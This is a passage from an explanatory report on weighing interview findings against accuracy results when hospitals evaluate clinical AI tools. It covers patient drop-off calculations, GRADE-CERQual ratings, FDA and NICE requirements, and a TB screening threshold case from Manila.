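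The best test would be to repeat the same interviews after a change of model, which researchers seldom do. The studies at Penda Health come close. The finding that clinical officers often didn't press the button for advice no longer applied once Penda made the advice automatic. But in the 2025 trial, clinical officers still fully followed only about a fifth of the reviewed warnings. The gap between receiving good advice and acting on it remained even though both the model and the design had changed. The comparison is rough, because skipping a button and overriding a warning are different acts.

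Findings about organisations can also become outdated quickly, as they did at ChatAI's hospital when the roster system changed. In England, trusts may find the paperwork for the chest-scan tools easier the second time.

A supplier's plans can also make a finding obsolete. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, stopped running isolated AI pilots that were unproven in real workflows or that its records supplier, Epic, was likely to duplicate. Even an accurate study of staff's experience with one of those tools might be of little use to the hospital a year later if staff were by then using Epic's version inside the patient record.

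It is therefore more useful to ask what each finding depends on than to sort findings into technical and social ones.

| Finding | What it depends on | What would make it lapse | How to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software changed "anxious" to "has anxiety" | The model and its instructions | A new model or prompt | Run the same scratch notes through the new version |
| Therapists wrote fuller notes for the model | A tool that needs typed input, and fear of invented details | A tool that works from recordings, or one that therapists trust with short notes | Watch therapists work and compare their inputs |
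| ChatAI could not read the new rosters | A government list of approved web domains, and an app with no means of connecting | Approval of the domain and a new link | Ask the IT department |
| Therapists answer for the finished note | Professional regulation | A change in the rules | Read the current rules |

The first of these checks is the easiest if the clinic kept the original inputs. A clinic that saved a few hundred scratch notes, with the right permissions, could test every new version of the tool on them. Researchers make this check possible for others when they report which version people used and when, as the DECIDE-AI guideline requires.

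Improvements to the model can also change how people behave. If a new version made far fewer mistakes, KidsAbility's therapists might trust it with shorter notes and finally save time. They might also read the drafts less closely, so the few remaining errors would be more likely to reach a child's record. The 2024 interviews could not have detected this change in behavior, because the therapists interviewed were still checking the drafts.

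## How to weigh qualitative findings against accuracy results

How much weight a piece of evidence deserves depends on whether it could change the decision at hand. A hospital that has a developer's accuracy score and the results of twenty interviews usually has to decide whether to buy the tool, fix a pilot that is going badly, extend the tool to more wards or stop using it, and each decision requires different evidence. A buyer needs to know how well the tool performs on patients like its own, and whether the hospital can supply what the tool depends on. Someone fixing a pilot needs to know where patients drop out of the process. A manager who wants to extend the tool needs evidence that the next ward resembles the last. A single serious hazard may be reason enough to stop using it.

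### Where patients drop out

Losses compound between a correct flag and a treated patient, and for a screening tool the sum can start earlier, with the people who never come to be screened. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people in a district have a treatable eye disease. The clinics screen 80% of them and get usable photographs of 80% of those they screen. The software detects the disease in 90% of the people with usable photographs, and 60% of those it refers go to the eye hospital. The programme then helps about 35 of the 100:

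$$100 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \approx 34.6$$

| Invented change | People helped | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | |
| Sensitivity rises from 90% to 95% | 36.5 | 1.9 |
| Usable photographs rise from 80% to 90% | 38.9 | 4.3 |
| Attendance rises from 60% to 80% | 46.1 | 11.5 |
| Usable photographs and attendance both rise | 51.8 | 17.3 |

The better model adds about two people, while better attendance adds about twelve. Even a perfect model would add fewer than four, because it can't help people who never come for screening, whose photographs are too dark, or who stay home after a referral.

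The calculation needs accurate rates, and each rate must describe only people with the disease who got through the previous step. If a clinic calculates attendance from everyone it refers, it includes people without the disease, who may be more or less likely to attend. Changing one step can also affect another. If the developer raises sensitivity by lowering the alert threshold, the software will refer more healthy people, the queue at the eye hospital will lengthen, and attendance may fall.

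Interviews can't produce the 60% figure, but a researcher who talks to ten people who missed their appointments may learn that the journey costs a day's wages. In that case, a mobile clinic would probably help more than a text reminder. Fieldwork can also uncover a step missing from the calculation, as when nurses in Thailand discouraged patients from joining the study. The hospital then needs its referral records to find out how many patients drop out because of each problem, and whether the mobile clinic made a difference.

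The same calculation shows that attendance is the number worth measuring. If the manager knows only that attendance is between 40% and 80%, the programme could be helping anywhere from 23 to 46 people. Whether sensitivity is 85% or 95% changes the estimate by only about four people, so another validation study would be a poor use of money in this district.

### Four combinations of accuracy and fit

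| | Fits the work | Fits the work badly |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on local patients | Extend in stages and measure whether patients benefit | Keep the model and change the work around it |
| Inaccurate on local patients | Stop or restrict use until a retest gives better results | Stop, or don't buy it |

"Accurate" here means accurate enough to improve on what patients would otherwise get. Many hospitals won't know which row of the table they are in, because measuring sensitivity locally requires enough patients who have the disease. If the tool catches 90 out of 100 such patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%, and finding those 100 takes about 2,000 patients if 5% have the disease. Interviewing more staff is cheaper, but it doesn't measure sensitivity.

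An accurate tool that suits the work is a good candidate for wider use, though it may not measurably benefit patients, as in the Penda Health trial. A hospital that extends its use in stages can compare wards that have the tool with wards still waiting for it.

If a tool is accurate but fits badly into clinical work, replacing the model with a more accurate one is likely to disappoint. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 randomised trials. The results leaned in favour of the AI in 74.1% of them, including ten of the 14 trials of predictive and decision-support tools. In the other four, the output often arrived as an alert that interrupted clinicians and required a response. In one of these, the software found many more potentially missing diagnoses than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and the measures of care quality did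 not significantly improve. Four trials is a small sample, and nobody randomly assigned tools to interrupt or not, so the interrupting tools may have had harder problems to solve.

*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, similarly reports that the tools with real clinical benefit tied their output to one specific action that someone could take at once. Colonoscopy software, for example, marks a suspected growth on the screen while the doctor is looking at it. Only 4.7% of the records in the review reported verified measures of workflow, so researchers have little data for testing whether this explains the benefit.

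A hospital in this position can change who receives the output, when it arrives or what staff must do next, as Beede's team did when it changed the rule for ungradable photographs. But if a tool accurately answers a question that nobody on the ward needs answered, changing the ward's work to suit it would be a mistake.

The most dangerous combination is probably an inaccurate tool that staff like. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 13 of 14 nurses described AI tools as supporting their decisions, and one credited them with reducing diagnostic errors. The researchers caution that these are perceptions, not evidence of better decisions. Enthusiasm can help at some steps of the pathway, but not enough to make up for a poor model. If the eye software's sensitivity were only 50% and keen nurses persuaded every patient to come for screening, the programme would help 24 people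 instead of 35. The software would wrongly clear 40 people with the disease, up from about six, and some of them would probably ignore later symptoms because they had been told their eyes were fine.

When a tool is both inaccurate and awkward, improving the workflow makes no sense. The Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients at Michigan, and coaching nurses to answer its alerts faster would not have helped find them. Staff who ignore such a tool may be protecting their patients, so low use is not always a problem.

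### When one hazard is enough

A single well-documented hazard can justify pausing a tool, whatever its average results. Suppose a note-writing assistant copies one patient's drug allergies into another patient's record. The saved recording and draft confirm the error, and the doctor who signed the note missed it. The hospital now knows that this error can happen, can get past a doctor's check and could kill someone. It can switch the feature off immediately, without first measuring how often the error occurs.

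The incident doesn't show that the assistant is worse than doctors writing their own notes, since they also make mistakes with allergies. Pausing a tool can also harm patients. If the eye programme helps 35 people a year, about three people go without treatment for each month it is paused. It is therefore reasonable to pause only the part that failed and to write down the conditions for resuming it. In the allergy case, those would be a known cause and an estimate of how often the error occurs. If staff check 300 randomly chosen notes and find no other instance, the true rate is probably below 1%, which may still be too high for an error of this kind.

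### How guideline panels divide the labour

Panels that write health guidelines face the same problem with much more evidence. Many use GRADE, whose evidence-to-decision framework lists the criteria a panel must judge before making a recommendation. Lewin, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *Qualitative Evidence Synthesis (QES) for Guidelines*, describe how World Health Organization (WHO) guideline teams fill it in. They mark qualitative evidence as "not applicable" to the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of those estimates and the resources required. They use it for how people value the outcomes, for equity, and for an option's acceptability and feasibility. A companion paper in the series, also called *Qualitative Evidence Synthesis (QES) for Guidelines*, describes reviews of randomised trials as the best source on effectiveness and qualitative reviews as better suited to acceptability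 and feasibility.

This division is sound for estimating the size of a benefit or harm, but it is too strict for discovering one. Panels can't weigh a harm that nobody has thought to measure, and such harms often first come up in interviews. The same is true of unrecorded work, such as the hours that staff spent on project management in the English chest-scan programme.

WHO applied the framework to software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The panel's tables covered benefits, harms, cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. WHO (2021) recommended that programmes may use the software instead of human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional and the certainty of the evidence low, and WHO (2025) kept it conditional. WHO also wants more data on accuracy in particular groups, such as smokers and people with HIV, and more qualitative research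 on what patients and staff think of the software.

Panels have less guidance on judging acceptability than on judging effects. According to *Strengthening implementation guidelines for HIV service delivery*, it remains unclear what evidence would establish that something is acceptable. One panel might be satisfied if ten nurses were content, while another might want to know how many nurses had asked for a transfer.

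### Rating confidence in a qualitative finding

GRADE-CERQual is a method for rating how much confidence to place in a finding that reviewers have drawn from several qualitative studies. Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, tell reviewers to record their concerns about each of the method's four components as very minor, minor, moderate or serious, and then to rate their overall confidence in the finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers rate each finding separately because the same studies may support one conclusion well and another badly.

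Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a review of 13 studies with 238 clinicians. Based on five studies with 119 participants, they had moderate confidence in the finding that introducing AI could take up more of clinicians' time or disrupt their workflows.

| Component | What reviewers ask | The finding that AI could cost time |
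|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Did the studies have problems in their design or conduct? | Minor concerns |
| Coherence | Does the finding fit the data from the studies? | Moderate concerns; clinicians in one of the five studies saw no change in time |
| Adequacy | Are the data plentiful and detailed enough? | Minor concerns |
| Relevance | Do the studies match the people, setting and subject of the review? | No concerns listed |

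A hospital considering an AI scribe in 2026 could reasonably disagree about relevance, because two of the five studies, with 76 of the 119 participants, were about older decision-support software that did not use machine learning. Under the rule Bogdanffy and colleagues applied, a second moderate concern would lower the rating to low.

They also had moderate confidence in the opposite finding, that AI could save clinicians time. Both ratings can be right, because they measure confidence that clinicians hold these views. According to *Nurses' Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice*, a high rating means that a finding is very likely to reasonably represent the subject under study. If that subject is an expectation, a high rating does not show whether the expectation will come true. *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Integration of AI in Diabetes Care*, for example,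 reports high confidence that people anticipate AI will make consultations more efficient. A manager could easily mistake this for evidence that it does.

The ratings also depend on judgement. Bogdanffy and colleagues recorded the same concerns for two other findings, moderate for adequacy and minor for methodology and coherence, but rated their confidence in them differently. They had high confidence that clinicians want to keep control over AI, and moderate confidence that some fear being replaced by it. This may be because six studies supported the first finding and three the second, but the written explanations don't mention it. The method's main advantage is that readers can spot such a difference and question it.

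### What regulators ask for

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States may have to show that people can use them safely. In human-factors testing, representative users perform the critical tasks (those in which a mistake could cause serious harm), usually in a simulation. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA set a minimum of 15 participants, or 15 from each group if the device has several distinct groups of users, such as nurses and patients.

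The FDA based the number 15 on an experiment published by Faulkner in 2003 rather than on a formula. The agency explained that the usual formulas assume a known and fixed chance of meeting each problem, equal for every user, and that none of this is true in practice. In the experiment, 60 people with varying experience used the same software, and Faulkner looked at how many of the known problems smaller groups of them would have found.

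| Group size | Average share of known problems found | Lowest share found by any group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Each participant after the 15th found very little that was new. But these percentages cover only the problems found in one piece of software, so they leave out any problem too rare to affect any of the 60 users. By the same arithmetic as for interviews, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including someone who makes an error that affects 10% of users, but only a 14% chance if the error affects 1%.

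The FDA calls this testing primarily qualitative because its purpose is to find out which part of the design led to an error and why, not how often the error occurs. A serious error that persists counts against the device unless the company can show that reducing it further is impractical and that the benefits outweigh the risk. Companies must also interview participants after the test, but interviews can't replace watching them do the tasks, because users may not notice their own errors.

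The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), dates from August. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed a sample report outline. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations for testing as unchanged.

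A separate FDA guidance from May 2026 sets out how much human factors information companies must submit. In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for manufacturers, officials gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the company improves only the detection algorithm, without changing the screen, users, training or labelling, it can submit a short statement that the change does not affect human factors. That is sensible when the concern is whether users can find the right button, but less convincing when it is how much they rely on the software, because doctors who see fewer false alarms may start to check each mark less carefully. Companies must still manage such risks internally, whatever they submit.

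The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which technologies are worth using. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* has sections on a product's performance, value and deployment. HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data-driven tech* (2022) reports that NICE first published the framework in 2018. In August 2022, it added requirements for AI and a smaller set of standards for products whose makers are still gathering evidence. NICE's *Digital health* page still directed companies to the framework in May 2026.

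NICE assesses newer products for early use and more established ones for routine use in its formal guidance. Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues write in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* that the final recommendations rest on clinical and cost effectiveness. Evidence that staff find a tool acceptable can therefore help it get into use, but is unlikely to earn it a recommendation by itself. DECIDE-AI covers what researchers should report and sets no standard for approval.

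A tool can pass the FDA's test and get a favourable NICE assessment but still be a poor choice for a particular clinic. Simulated use can't show whether the clinic has anyone free to answer the alerts, and a national estimate of value assumes typical staffing.

### Combining the two kinds of result

Researchers often report interviews and measurements in separate chapters and leave readers to connect them. One remedy is a joint display, a table that shows both kinds of result side by side for each topic and states what they imply together. The following display uses the invented eye programme.

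| Step | Records | Interviews and observation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable photographs | 80% overall, but 65% at one clinic | Nurses there can't darken the room | Buy a blind before changing the software |
| Detection | 90% | Nurses rarely look again at a photograph the software has cleared | Nobody will catch the missed cases, so have a specialist check a sample |
| Attendance | 60% | Nurses believe that nearly everyone goes | Nurses mostly hear from the patients who went, so interview some who did not |

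The last row is the most useful because the two sources disagree. Researchers will miss such disagreements if they choose quotations that match the numbers, so they should deliberately look for contradictions. The contradiction explains why none of the nurses had suggested doing anything about attendance, though it doesn't mean they were careless.

Researchers can also follow a thread, which means taking a finding from one dataset and pursuing it through the others. For example, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tuberculosis screening project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, chose the score above which its X-ray software would refer people for a sputum test. The researchers interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials. Staff stressed that test results had to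 come back quickly because people in Tondo move around so much.

The laboratory could return fast results for about 30 software referrals a day, and the site screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. Radiologists had referred the same share before the software arrived, and the team expected staff to accept the software more readily if it matched that rate. The team began with a threshold of 25, slightly below the score that would have matched the radiologists, to avoid missing cases.

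| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Confirmed cases per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 23 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 49 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 42 |

The team raised the threshold to 28 after two weeks, based on data from 88 people. The confidence interval for the referral rate in this group runs from roughly 27% to 48%, so the true rate may have been within the limit. But the change was easy to reverse, and a backlog at the laboratory would have harmed patients. The formal interviews came later, between January and April 2023, so they could influence only the second change, to 32, in July.

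For every 1,000 people screened, that second change saved about 79 tests, and the project confirmed about seven fewer cases. Chance could just about explain the fall in cases, and the two groups were screened at different times. An accuracy study could have predicted the trade-off between tests and cases, but not that speed mattered so much in Tondo or that the laboratory would limit the choice.

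Qualitative work can also run inside a randomised trial. Interviews before the trial can reveal that staff don't understand the tool, in time to fix the problem. Interviews during the trial can explain why some wards use it less. Researchers can use the trial's logs to choose whom to interview, such as the ten clinicians who overrode the most advice, instead of relying on volunteers. They should finish the main analysis of the interviews before they know the trial's result, or they will be tempted to look for reasons for it in what people said. Being interviewed may change how clinicians use the tool, so it is safer to interview only some of them and check whether their use changes afterwards.

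### The dispute over rank

Some researchers hold that qualitative findings should only generate hypotheses, which measurement must then test. They can point out that studies in this field interview few people, rarely chosen at random, that analysts with different questions draw different themes from the same transcripts, and that clinicians have sincerely reported time savings that did not show up in the logs. On this view, a hospital that changes its workflow because of twelve interviews is acting on an untested hypothesis.

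Claims about how much a tool helps need measured results. But a hospital with a confirmed case of mixed-up allergies should not have to wait for a measured rate before acting. And when the question is what staff understand or object to, their own account is the most direct evidence available.

The opposing argument is that accuracy figures are less objective than they look, because they depend on which patients entered the dataset and how somebody labelled them. Epic and the Michigan researchers, for instance, defined sepsis differently. In *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (2023), a study of migrant screening, people had a laboratory test for tuberculosis only if their X-ray looked suspicious or a clinician suspected the disease. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made the software's sensitivity look too high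 and its specificity too low. The following invented figures show how.

| Invented data | Software flags people with tuberculosis | Software flags people without it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 people screened | 85 of 100 | 190 of 1,900 | 85% | 90% |
| The 280 who had a laboratory test | 75 of 80 | 120 of 200 | 94% | 40% |

Both rows use the same software. The researchers also dropped 207 images from the analysis of one product, CAD4TB, because it gave no valid score for them. This leaves the same kind of gap as the ungradable photographs missing from the 2019 Thai test. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* (2023) adds that the software performs differently across places and groups, so each programme has to choose its own threshold, and that frequent new versions make that choice harder.

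This is a good reason not to use an accuracy figure from elsewhere in a local calculation. But the figure is not a matter of interpretation in the way that a theme is, because two analysts with the same records and the same rules will get the same sensitivity. In the migrant study, we can also work out the direction of the error from how people came to be tested. The researchers argue that their comparison between the software and the radiologists still holds, because the selection affected both similarly. A buyer choosing between products could use that comparison, but a manager estimating how many cases a programme will miss should not use the percentages.

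The critics' question about who is missing from the data can lead to a better measurement. At Tondo, people who scored below the threshold and had no symptoms did not get a sputum test, so the project can't tell how many cases it missed after it raised the threshold to 32. It could estimate this by testing a random sample of them. If 500 such people all tested negative, the share of the group with detectable tuberculosis would probably be at most about 0.6%. Those tests would take up roughly 17 days of the laboratory's capacity for software referrals.
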